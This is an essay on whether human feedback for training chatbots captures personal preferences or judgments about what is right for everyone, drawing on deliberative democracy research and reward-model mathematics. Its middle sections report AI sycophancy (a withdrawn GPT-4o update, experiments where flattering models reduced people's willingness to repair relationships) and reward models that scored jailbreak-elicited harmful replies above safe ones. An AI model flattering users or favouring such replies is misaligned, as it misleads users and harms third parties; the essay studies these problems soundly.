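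Jane Mansbridge and colleagues argued in 2010 that self-interest, within limits set by fairness, belongs in democratic deliberation. If a facilitator tells everyone to think only of the community, a sawmill worker may feel selfish mentioning her own job. The group then underestimates the harm that closing the mill would do. People who are used to speaking up for themselves may present their interests as the public's, so the loss could fall mostly on those with the least power.

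The example with 100 voters shows the harm this could do, because public-spirited voters depend on other people being frank about their own interests. Suppose the supporters of *b* modestly say it is worth 1 to them instead of 100. The average utility then appears to be 0.5 under either option, so the supporters of *a* have no reason to switch, however public-spirited they are (if γ is 1, they are indifferent).

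Defenders of the citizen role can accept this. openDemocracy's *The purpose of deliberative democracy* quotes Mill's view that a citizen in public discussion must "weigh interests not his own". On this view, people must consider other people's interests as well as their own, which they can do without hiding what they stand to lose. Organisers could ask everyone in confidence how the decision would affect them personally, and give the group a summary before it discusses what would be fair. The group would then know about the sawmill workers' losses even if no worker wanted to raise them.

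### Speaking for people who were not there

Supporters of deliberative polls say that a random sample mirrors the public and that discussion filters out uninformed opinions. Lafont replies that the discussion stops the sample from mirroring the public. Participants resemble everyone else when they arrive, but by the end they have learned and thought so much that they are more like experts. She calls it "usurpation" to present their new opinions as the voice of the people, most of whom took no part.

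People who weren't on the panel also cannot assume that they would have agreed with the majority if they had taken part, because the participants in the minority heard the same evidence and discussed it for just as long. And if the reason to follow the majority is that it makes better decisions, Lafont asks why the panel should mirror the public at all, since a panel of experts, or one that excluded biased citizens, might make even better ones.

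Lafont also doubts that leaving the public out works in the long run. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed that a commission, partly representative of the public, should oversee criminal sentencing, so that politicians could not exploit anger about a horrific crime. Lafont answers that Europeans resist calls for the death penalty because most of them have a settled view against it. A commission that made good decisions without persuading the public would leave people as easy to inflame as before.

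Fishkin and Siu (2025), in *Deliberative Polling® on Environmental Issues*, reject the charge of usurpation, arguing that deliberative polls replace uninformed or "phantom" opinions with reasoned judgments. This is a good answer if the alternative is an ordinary poll, which also relies on a sample and leaves most people out. It is weaker if the alternative is a referendum or an elected parliament, because citizens took part in choosing the outcome or the representatives. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have also proposed a national holiday on which all voters could deliberate, which would largely meet the objection but would be very expensive.

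How serious the objection is depends on what the answers measure. If the household's answer of 60 euros is a judgment about a fair charge, the participants can publish their reasons, and people who didn't take part can judge those reasons for themselves. But the agency can't treat 60 euros as what the forest is worth to households that never joined the discussion.

Lafont would keep such panels. A minority could use a panel's verdict to challenge the majority, by showing that a representative sample came to share the minority's view after hearing the evidence. The verdict would reopen the public debate, but citizens and their representatives would still make the decision.

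### When nobody has to pay

It is easy to be public-spirited in a survey. The Dutch commuters were much more willing to spend existing taxes than their own income. A real vote only partly solves this problem, because a single ballot rarely decides the result. A voter with a one in 10,000 chance of changing the result can feel generous by supporting a 60-euro tax at an average cost of 0.6 cents.

The Amsterdam experiment gives only a little evidence on this. People chose projects within a budget of 100 million euros, and picking both the car tunnel and the traffic lessons used up 90 million. In two of the four rounds, they could also recommend a higher household tax to fund more projects, or lower spending and a rebate. The share of people who chose each project did not differ much between rounds, so making taxes adjustable apparently did not change their priorities much. But nobody's tax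 bill depended on the answers, and the rounds took place at different times.

A citizen can reply that a judgment doesn't need money at stake to be sincere. We trust judges more, for example, when they have no financial stake in their cases. Low stakes are a bigger problem for a consumer's answer, which is supposed to report what the person would actually give up.

They can still make a citizen careless. Someone who will never see the bill may approve 60 euros per household without asking whether the poorest households can afford it. An agency can reduce this risk by naming the tax, saying who will pay it, and committing in advance to act on the result. Real stakes, like those in the Lyon experiment, also make it harder to mistake politeness for willingness to pay.

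## Do current AI feedback methods ask people as consumers or as citizens?

Chatbot developers face much the same choice as the agency in Ilomantsi. When they ask people to judge a chatbot's replies, they can ask either what people like or what would be right for everyone. The usual way to train a chatbot on these judgments is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides into four steps. First, people rank alternative replies to the same prompt. Second, if several people judged the same replies, the developer combines their rankings. Third, the developer uses the results to train a reward model, which can score any reply. Fourth, the developer adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher.

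Many of the datasets behind reward models assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Replies with equal scores each win half the time, and a reply that leads by 1 point wins about 73 per cent of the time. Training works backwards from the choices, so if 73 of 100 people chose A, the reward model learns to score A about 1 point higher than the other reply. Those 73 people may have enjoyed reading A, or they may have thought that a chatbot ought to answer everyone that way. The formula treats both cases alike, so one score can combine answers to different questions.

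### Users, referees and representatives

The simplest question is which reply a person likes. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two replies and asks which they prefer, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presumes that their choices help train later reward models. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of chatbots tuned to individual users, people talked to four models at once for two minutes and were then asked to "Rank the models according to your preferences". People who answer such questions are close to consumers, although they don't pay more for a better reply.

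*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Meta's Community Alignment dataset, for which 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India talked to a model about something related to their values and ranked its replies. Their instructions were to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences" when ranking. This wording excludes other people's opinions, whereas the Finnish consumer questionnaire used "solely" to exclude other people's welfare. An annotator who thinks that chatbots should never flatter anyone can rank replies on that basis, because it is her own opinion.

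Other raters apply set criteria whatever their own preferences, as a referee does. For InstructGPT, an RLHF project that OpenAI described in 2022, labellers had to "evaluate these outputs to ensure that they are helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne quotes the researchers as saying that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They also tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. DeepMind asked raters whether replies broke particular rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". None of these raters had to say what they wanted for themselves or what would be best for society.

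In 2022, Anthropic let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. This probably mixed the consumer and citizen roles, because a reply's helpfulness depends mostly on the user, while its harmlessness depends partly on other people.

Coyne argues that raters can extend the developer's judgment to new cases, supply evidence about facts or public opinion, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. The question "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" suits representatives and is clearly a citizen's question. But Coyne thinks that asking people which reply they prefer can also give them authority. Authority determines how much their answers count, but people who have it can still answer as consumers, just as a legislator can vote for whatever benefits her own household.

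The wording is also only a rough guide to what raters are thinking, as the New Zealand water survey showed. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people interpret identical questions differently and sometimes make up a preference on the spot. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

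### When users like being flattered

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the users' ratings.

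Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how flattery from AI affects people. In one experiment, 804 people read about a quarrel from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The forum had blamed the writer. Participants then read an AI reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum, and answered questions as if they were the writer. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own, over eight rounds of chat, with a model that the researchers had made either flattering or not.

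These are the differences that flattery made, in points on scales from 1 to 7:

| | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People still rated the flattering replies about 9 per cent higher for quality in both experiments. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. In the version that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026, which covers three experiments with 2,405 people, flattery again made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. Across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did.

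Some of the harm from a flattering reply falls on the other person in the quarrel, who never rates it. The flattering replies were less likely to mention that person or consider their point of view. The situation resembles the dictator games in which teams discussed how much to give to people outside the discussion. A dataset such as Community Alignment may be especially prone to this problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that it contains relatively more material about moral and interpersonal matters, and about how people see themselves, than two other well-known preference datasets.

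The ratings may not even measure the user's own interests well. Someone who loses a friend because a chatbot told her she was right has been badly served as a consumer too. This allows a same-construct reading, in which she would have rated the reply lower if she had foreseen the result. The experiments are also limited as evidence about training, because each person saw only one kind of reply and so never chose between flattery and candour. They also measured whether people intended to apologise, not whether they did. Finally, the reported ratings don't show how people think a chatbot should answer everyone, since someone could enjoy being flattered and still want developers to prevent it.

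### Driverless cars for other people

Researchers had already found such a gap in attitudes to driverless cars. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys of 1,928 Americans about cars that cannot avoid killing somebody. In one survey, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. People wanted others to buy cars that would save the most lives, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers at all costs.

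This could be another free-rider problem, because my neighbour's self-sacrificing car makes me safer when I cross the road, while my own puts me at greater risk when I am in it. A law that applied to all cars should remove that problem. Yet people disapproved of such a law, and said they would be less likely to buy a driverless car if it existed. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median likelihood of buying one was 59 without regulation and 21 with it. (Buyers could still avoid the risk by keeping an ordinary car, so the law would not have removed the problem completely.)

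The result also shows that there is more than one kind of "citizen" question. People can think a car's choice is moral without wanting the government to require it. A developer who asks which chatbot reply is most ethical may therefore get a different answer from one who asks what rule all chatbots should follow.

Later surveys only partly repeated the pattern. Takaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, found that people in Britain and Japan were less willing to buy a car with a compulsory ethical setting than one that let them choose. But Japanese respondents preferred cars that saved pedestrians, so buyers do not always put themselves first. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, asked some people to consider what they would want if they didn't know which of the affected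 people they would be. Those people then gave more support to a policy of saving the most lives. This exercise is close to Harsanyi's test of impersonal judgment, and it changed people's answers without any group discussion.

### Asking the public for rules

Some developers have asked members of the public how AI systems should behave. In Anthropic's *constitutional AI*, a model judges replies by a written list of principles, replacing some of the human raters. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports on the exercise and the model Anthropic trained with the resulting principles. That model showed less social bias than a comparison model and performed about as well on language and mathematics.

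The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on statements but cannot reply to each other. They could write their own proposals, which few surveys allow, but didn't have to defend them. So they answered a citizen's question without group discussion.

Meta's community forums with Stanford did include discussion. They are the two deliberative polls, on the metaverse and generative AI, in which Goyal and colleagues measured how people changed places. The second brought together people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. Most participants in each country thought that chatbots should be able to use past conversations to improve their replies, as long as people were informed. They were judging a rule for everyone, after hearing other people's objections.

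OpenAI used individual questionnaires for *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranking four possible replies to each prompt and explaining their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed some of its rules as a result.

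OpenAI says people ranked the replies by their own preferences. It acknowledges that the study was designed to reveal individual preferences, and that people did not necessarily consider wider effects such as large-scale political persuasion. OpenAI therefore used something close to consumer answers to help revise rules that apply to everyone.

### The same replies, ranked for oneself and for the world

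Participants in the OpenAI study also answered the citizen's question. After ranking the replies by their own values and preferences, they ranked them again by what would be best for the world. The published data contain 18,384 of each kind of ranking, from 1,012 people. *Collective alignment* does not compare the two. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later post about the same study, concentrates on the criteria for a good reply that participants proposed and rated.

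One prompt in the data asked whether people should stop eating beef. The four replies were a balanced summary (A), a defence of personal choice (B), a defence of beef as part of many cultures (C) and an argument for giving it up (D). Fourteen people ranked the replies twice, once by personal preference and once by what they thought best for the world. Eight gave the same ranking both times, and four others only made or broke ties. Of the 84 pairwise comparisons, six per person, only 6 reversed. Five of those reversals came from one participant, who personally liked C best but thought A best for the world because it took no side.

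We can't tell from one prompt how far the rankings differ across the whole dataset. Even if they rarely differ, that would be weak evidence that the roles don't matter. People ranked the same four replies twice in quick succession, so many may have repeated their first ranking. For that first ranking, they were also asked about their values, which could include views about society. Most participants weren't judging replies to a question of their own, and in 41 per cent of cases they said they were not at all likely to ask a chatbot anything similar, so they may have been answering as citizens from the start.

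The criteria look more like public rules, since many begin "The model should". Participants rated each criterion from −10 to 10, with negative numbers for things a reply ought to avoid. Hitzig and colleagues then tested the criteria on new replies. When two replies had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. This could mean that people like replies that break their own rules, or that they disagree with one another about what a good reply is.

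These are the main sources of feedback, sorted by what people had to judge:

| Source | What people judged | Group discussion? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's choice between two replies | Which reply they preferred | No |
| *PRISM-X* | Which model they preferred | No |
| Community Alignment | Which reply fitted their preferences, values and interests | No |
| InstructGPT | Whether replies were helpful, truthful and harmless | No, but labellers could ask the researchers about hard cases |
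| Anthropic's 2022 ratings | Which replies were helpful or harmless, as they understood the words | No, but an online channel covered hard cases |
| OpenAI's 2025 study | Which reply was best for them, then for the world | No |
| Anthropic's 2023 public exercise | Which principles a chatbot should follow | No |
| Meta and Stanford's forums | What the technology and its makers should do | Yes |

Only the forums both asked people as citizens and included group discussion. None of these exercises compared consumer answers before and after discussion, so they cannot show whether discussion changes what people's feedback measures.

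### Letting a machine write the group's statement

Discussion is expensive to organise, and several research groups now use language models to do part of the work. The best-known system is the "Habermas Machine", which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a political question. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, explain how the machine turns these opinions into a group statement:

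1. A language model drafts 16 possible statements.
2. Another model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. The machine produces four winning statements in this way.
4. The members rank these four themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's statement.

Tessler and colleagues found that groups moved towards a common position and that minority opinions had some influence on the winning statements. But this convergence doesn't show that people started to reason as citizens, because people can also converge by compromising, as they did over donations in the German experiment.

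There is also less reason to expect members of these groups to search for public reasons in the way Elster described, because they write to a machine and don't have to persuade one another. The sawmill owner could type "My mill needs the timber", and the machine could then write that many local families depend on forestry. The group's statement would contain a public reason that the owner never had to find or defend.

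A statement can also win without giving the minority any reason to accept it. In an example from Chooi and colleagues, a language model writes 99 neutral summaries and one statement that insults a minority. If voters regard the neutral summaries as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins. Chooi and colleagues propose letting groups block statements in proportion to their size. For example, 30 per cent of members could block a statement if they all preferred more than 70 per cent of the alternatives to it. This protects minorities, but a group can veto a statement for selfish reasons as easily as for public ones.

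Other tools select statements that people have written. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) describes Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding. Each participant writes an opinion and votes on a few others, and a model fills in the missing votes. The platform then identifies *bridging* statements, which win approval from groups that usually disagree. Polis uses a similar method.

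Votes can show how many people approve of a statement, but not whether they approve as consumers or as citizens. Participants who want their statement to win have some reason to write one that their opponents can accept. But "everyone should pay less tax" could win approval from every group because each person would like to pay less. When Hafid and colleagues compared methods for selecting opinions, no method was best on every measure of how well the results represented participants and how varied they were.

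Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue that AI should summarise, translate and moderate but leave the reasoning to people, because the benefits of deliberation depend on people justifying their views to one another. They also warn that users may prefer being validated to being challenged. A discussion tool trained on users' ratings could therefore learn to flatter participants when it should ask them for reasons their neighbours could accept.

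## Which human judgments should AI systems learn from?

Imagine a company gives a woman a free blender in exchange for an online review. The blender is quiet but overheats. She asks a chatbot for a persuasive review that leaves out the overheating and the gift. Reply A is the review she asked for, and it is misleading although every sentence in it is true. Reply B praises the quiet motor just as warmly, but warns about the overheating and says the blender was free.

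In this example, whose numbers are invented, a developer asks people to choose between replies A and B to train a reward model. When asked which reply they would rather receive if they had made the request, people choose A about 82% of the time, which is log-odds of 1.5. When asked which reply a chatbot ought to give anyone who makes this request, they choose B about 88% of the time, which is log-odds of 2. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of people who choose one reply to people who choose the other. In the Bradley–Terry model, they equal the difference between the two replies' scores.

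Suppose the developer pools the answers without recording which question each person answered. If 60 per cent are consumer answers, the share of choices for A is

0.6 × 0.818 + 0.4 × 0.119 = 0.538,

and the reward model learns that A is better by ln(0.538 / 0.462) = 0.15. Other mixtures teach it other lessons:

| Consumer answers : citizen answers | Choices for A | Learned lead of A over B |
|---|---|---|
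| 80:20 | 68% | 0.74 |
| 70:30 | 61% | 0.44 |
| 60:40 | 54% | 0.15 |
| 50:50 | 47% | −0.13 |
| 30:70 | 33% | −0.71 |

With a 60:40 mix of answers, the replies look almost equally good, although most people had a clear favourite whichever question they answered. A million more answers in the same proportions would only make the estimate of 0.15 more precise. Which reply wins depends on whether consumer answers make up more than about 55 per cent of the data, and that share may depend only on which question was cheaper to ask.

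### When the reward model cannot see the question

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this problem *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input. It includes who the raters are, what mistakes they make and which question they answered. They prove that, with enough data, a standard reward model ranks replies by *Borda count*, which is how often each reply beats the others on average. They also prove that no method can always recover the average utility of replies from comparisons alone.

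Their experiment used Anthropic's 2022 ratings. For half of the comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful and honest reply, and for the other half the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and another on both. They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into harmful replies, and on ordinary questions:

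| Training data | Scored the harmful reply above the safe one | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness ratings | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Pooling therefore produced a compromise that nobody had chosen, under which a quarter of the tricks worked. To partly fix this, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each reply a range of possible scores instead of one. The ranges were wider for the pooled data, which showed that something was missing. When replies were compared by the bottom of their ranges, one of these models scored the harmful reply higher 13.4 per cent of the time. It matched raters' judgments of helpfulness 66.2 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the standard model trained on both halves.

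A developer can see from a wide range of replies that people disagreed, but not why. In the blender example, the split might be between people answering as consumers and people answering as citizens, or between people who write reviews and people who read them. The developer can tell which only from a record of the question.

### Losing track of how much people care

Pooling can also go wrong when everyone answers as a consumer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants. Low-income students need to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme, but most raters have high incomes and would rather read about something else.

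Suppose that 30 of 100 students have low incomes. Advice about the grant is worth 1 to each of them and nothing to the others. A reply on another subject is worth 0.2 to each of the 70 high-income students and nothing to the rest. If the log-odds of a choice are five times the difference in value, low-income students pick the grant advice 99 per cent of the time, and high-income students pick the other reply 73 per cent of the time. The other reply wins by 51 choices to 49, even though it is worth only 0.14 per student on average and the grant advice is worth 0.30. The low-income students care five times as much, but their choices are only somewhat more consistent.

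Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of loss by its distortion, as theorists do for voting rules. Here that means the best average utility a model could give its users, divided by what the trained model gives them, in the worst case. They show that some loss is unavoidable. Let β (beta) be the number that converts differences in utility into log-odds, which was 5 for the students. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

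(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. Users could then get as little as 40 per cent of the average utility they might have had.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. Ordinary RLHF fits one set of scores to everybody's choices, as if they all came from one user. When β is large, its worst case is at least about twice as bad as that of Nash learning. Developers usually also keep the trained model close to the original one. The distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with β or have no limit, depending on how the developer picks the pairs of replies to compare.

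These worst cases assume that each choice reflects what the rater personally gets from a reply. If the developer instead asked what the chatbot should tell every applicant, some high-income students would presumably choose the grant advice, much as a little public spirit changed the votes in the two-option election. That could make the chatbot more useful on average, but the developer could no longer add up the choices as measures of personal benefit, for the reason Nyborg gave about payment surveys.

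Knowing more about users also helps. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that gives different replies to different groups, which may overlap. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. A chatbot could likewise mention the Pell Grant only to students who might qualify. This doesn't solve the blender problem, because the same person is both a consumer and a citizen. A woman may want reply A today and think tomorrow that nobody should get such a reply, and the chatbot can follow only one of those judgments.

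### Learning from what users want

The best reason to learn from users is respect. *SIGMA* (2026) gives this view in a model specification, a set of written rules like OpenAI's Model Spec. Under *SIGMA*'s specification, the model should treat users as intelligent adults because they live with the consequences of decisions about their own lives. It should point out risks they may have missed and then accept their choices.

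There is also a practical reason to take people at their word. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that a system that tries to infer what users "truly" value may project arbitrary interpretations onto them. But it adds that a system that simply serves expressed wants will reinforce impulses that people later reject. For small decisions such as buying groceries or planning a trip, a person's stated choice is usually good enough.

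A chatbot trained only on users' choices between replies would give the blender's reviewer reply A, because she wants it and the shoppers who will buy an overheating blender have no say. The specification in *SIGMA* excludes "genuinely harmful conduct", so it avoids this outcome only if misleading shoppers counts as such conduct, which the reviewer's preference can't determine.

A defender could point out that users are also shoppers. Each might gain from writing one misleading review but lose from the thousands that other people write. If the developer asked users which rule would serve them best, selfish users could well vote for B. This is the free-rider problem again, so the case for users' preferences is stronger if developers ask about rules as well as individual replies.

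### Learning from what the public thinks right

The case for public judgments is stronger when a system affects people who don't use it. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* that choosing a powerful system's goals means choosing the future it will try to bring about, so the people who will live in that future should choose. In their view, a system that affects everybody should follow everybody's considered judgments, while a local government should follow those of the people it affects.

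For product reviews, the relevant public includes shoppers, honest reviewers and rival manufacturers. After discussion they would probably prefer B, because a reviewer who defended A would have to explain to shoppers why they shouldn't know about the overheating. But they might instead decide that everybody already discounts glowing reviews and that a chatbot that adds warnings is a nuisance.

Konya and colleagues take no firm position on how to combine people's judgments when they disagree. This is a serious gap, because a majority vote, an average and a veto for those at risk could produce different chatbots. Public agreement also doesn't make a rule correct. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) accepts that democratic procedures can make rules more legitimate, but notes that majorities have often endorsed discrimination.

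### Public limits with room for users

Developers could use public judgments to set limits and defaults, and let users decide everything else. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) gives the example of someone who wants a rude or sarcastic chatbot. Allowing this may be acceptable, but letting people create a racist chatbot risks serious harm to others. Limits can also require a chatbot to do something, such as present several viewpoints on whether cannabis should be legal.

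In the blender case, the public might set a limit against hiding known safety faults and a default of mentioning free gifts. A user could switch off that default on websites that already label reviews involving free gifts. She would also choose the length, the tone and how enthusiastically to praise the motor, so she would get reply B in her own style.

A developer with separate scores for the two kinds of answer could program this limit directly, by picking the reply that users like best among those that pass a public threshold. If the developer instead added the scores together, giving the public score a weight of w, A's lead would be 1.5 − 2w, so B would win whenever w was above 0.75. But if users came to prefer A by 5 points, A would win at any weight below 2.5. With a threshold, a reply that fails is excluded however much users want to mislead shoppers.

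Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, work out the mathematics for a broader class of such rules. They show how to maximise people's total welfare while capping the harm to any person or group, or while trading personal losses against public gains at a stated rate. Their results assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the same measurable features. The method makes the cap explicit, but someone still has to choose its level.

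This approach uses each kind of answer for what it does best, and it needs public agreement on relatively few questions. Its weak point is the boundary between preferences and limits. Almost any reply affects someone else a little, so the public could treat every preference as a matter for limits if it wanted to.

### What a good assistant would do

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that developers should align each AI system with norms suited to its role, and not aim at preferences at all. People likewise expect different things of a doctor and a salesperson. In a hypothetical survey they describe, most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories. This is useful evidence about what users would enjoy, but it doesn't show that such a model would be good, all things considered, since copyright holders might deserve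 a veto however many people wanted the stories.

Tan and colleagues argue that much of current practice already works this way. A rater who judges whether a reply is truthful is applying a standard, even if the developer calls the result a preference. For a general-purpose chatbot, they propose the ideal of a good assistant, which admits when it doesn't know what a person wants, leaves hard choices to that person and respects other people's interests. Such an assistant might talk someone out of acting in anger and refuse to harm others directly.

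A good assistant, like a decent ghostwriter, would probably offer the reviewer reply B even if most people said they wanted A. This norm has an advantage over public limits because it doesn't depend directly on polls. It still partly depends on public opinion, though, because people disagree about what a good assistant does, and Tan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate the standards. Someone therefore has to ask the public a citizen's question about the assistant's role instead of about single replies. In practice this comes close to setting public limits, and the two approaches would differ mainly if the public approved of something that a good assistant shouldn't do.

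### What discussion would change about the data

Suppose some raters discuss misleading reviews in small groups, and the developer then asks them which reply they would rather receive. On the same-construct reading, they answer the same question as raters who had no discussion, but with more information and less error. If their log-odds for reply A rose from 1.5 to 3 because they made fewer mistakes, the number choosing it would rise from 82 to 95 in 100. The developer could replace the ordinary ratings with these better ones, or save money by collecting fewer of them.

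On the different-construct reading, people who have discussed the matter may hear "Which would you rather receive?" as "Which should people receive?". Suppose 30 in 100 raters answer as citizens before a discussion and 70 in 100 afterwards. The reward model then goes from favouring A by 0.44 to favouring B by 0.71, as the table of mixtures shows, although the raters' wants and judgments and the question's wording have not changed. A developer who believed the same-construct reading would conclude that people had discovered they wanted B all along.

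If this is what happens, developers need both citizen and consumer answers, with labels. The label should record the exact question, whose interests it told people to consider, and whether they had discussed it. For example, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* told people to rely solely on their personal preferences, and an instruction like that should stay attached to the ratings when other developers reuse them. Asking raters the same question twice can't replace these labels. It would catch the annotator in a study by Ghafouri and colleagues who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. But as they point out, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly consistent while measuring something the developer didn't intend. Someone who always answers as a citizen will look just as consistent, even when the developer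 wanted personal preferences.

Labelling answers is sensible even for a developer who doesn't know which reading is right, because nobody can reliably separate unlabelled answers later. If the answers turn out to measure the same thing, the developer can still merge them.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that the setting in which people express preferences helps to shape those preferences. A secret ballot protects voters from pressure, while a public vote makes them answerable to others. The results can differ, and neither is simply what people "really" want. The same may be true of citizen and consumer answers.

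This goes further than the different-construct reading, which assumes that people have a private preference and a public judgment for researchers to find. It means that a developer can't justify a question by calling it neutral, and has to say what the answers are for. Some settings are still worse than others. For example, a rater's answers are poor evidence of what she wants if her employer can see them.

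Revel and Pénigaud would use AI summaries of public opinion as a guide to help people understand one another, not to make binding decisions. This advice is hard to apply to a reward model, because its scores shape how a chatbot trained on it responds in millions of conversations. The closest way to follow the advice would be to publish the limits, let people challenge them and revise them regularly.

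### Who asks, and whom

The developer usually chooses the question, and can choose one that gets the answer it wants. A company that wants keen users can ask which reply people like, and one that wants to avoid lawsuits can ask which reply is responsible. Handing the choice to a public panel doesn't solve this, because somebody still has to write the panel's question. Collecting both kinds of answer and publishing the wording of the questions would at least let outsiders see how much the answers depend on it.

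Developers also choose whom to ask. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* remarks that a model "aligned to aggregate preference" is aligned to whichever preferences developers happened to sample with their annotation budget. Public deliberation has not solved this problem. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), experiments with online deliberation still involve a tiny fraction of Americans, let alone people from other cultures, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has fully built the results of its public deliberations into its models.

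One answer is to consult everyone affected. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes this as the democratic way to write a model's principles, as opposed to deriving them from expert theories. For a chatbot used worldwide, developers can only consult a sample of those people. Tan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a harm would affect most, who often know most about it. In the blender case, a developer could recruit more people who have bought dangerous products because of a review. That would improve the evidence about harm but make the panel less representative of the public it speaks for.

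### Cost and scale

Consumer ratings are easy to collect because users supply them while they chat. Enríquez and colleagues say that citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 people, and that even well-funded deliberative polls reach only a few hundred. Meta's online polls were much larger, but no developer could hold a discussion about every pair of replies.

Group discussion doesn't need to cover every rating if public judgments only set limits and defaults. A few hundred people could discuss whether chatbots should help hide product faults, and ordinary raters could then check replies against the resulting rule. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly point out that developers can learn something about whether ratings are valid by repeating a small subset of questions.

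AI could make discussion cheaper. Enríquez and colleagues report that the cost of running models has fallen roughly tenfold a year for work of the same quality. But they warn that AI summaries tend to under-represent minority views, which would be a serious fault in a process meant to protect people whom majorities overlook. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) adds that relying on language models can weaken the legitimacy of important decisions, and suggests that simpler algorithms may be preferable even when they perform less well. Decisions about the limits on a widely used chatbot are important enough for that advice to apply.

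### Overriding users

The most serious objection to public judgments is that they could give strangers control over how a user lives. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when, if ever, an AI system may resist a user's wishes for the sake of her long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define it. A public that disapproves of gambling, risky sports or odd diets could use a chatbot's rules to make these harder to pursue.

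It matters here who would be harmed. If the reviewer asked the chatbot for help planning a dangerous solo hike, she would be taking most of the risk herself, and a citizen who wanted it to refuse would be substituting his judgment for hers. With the misleading review, she gets the blender but the people who get burned are others. The public has a much stronger claim to set a limit in that case, and it can do so without deciding what is good for her.

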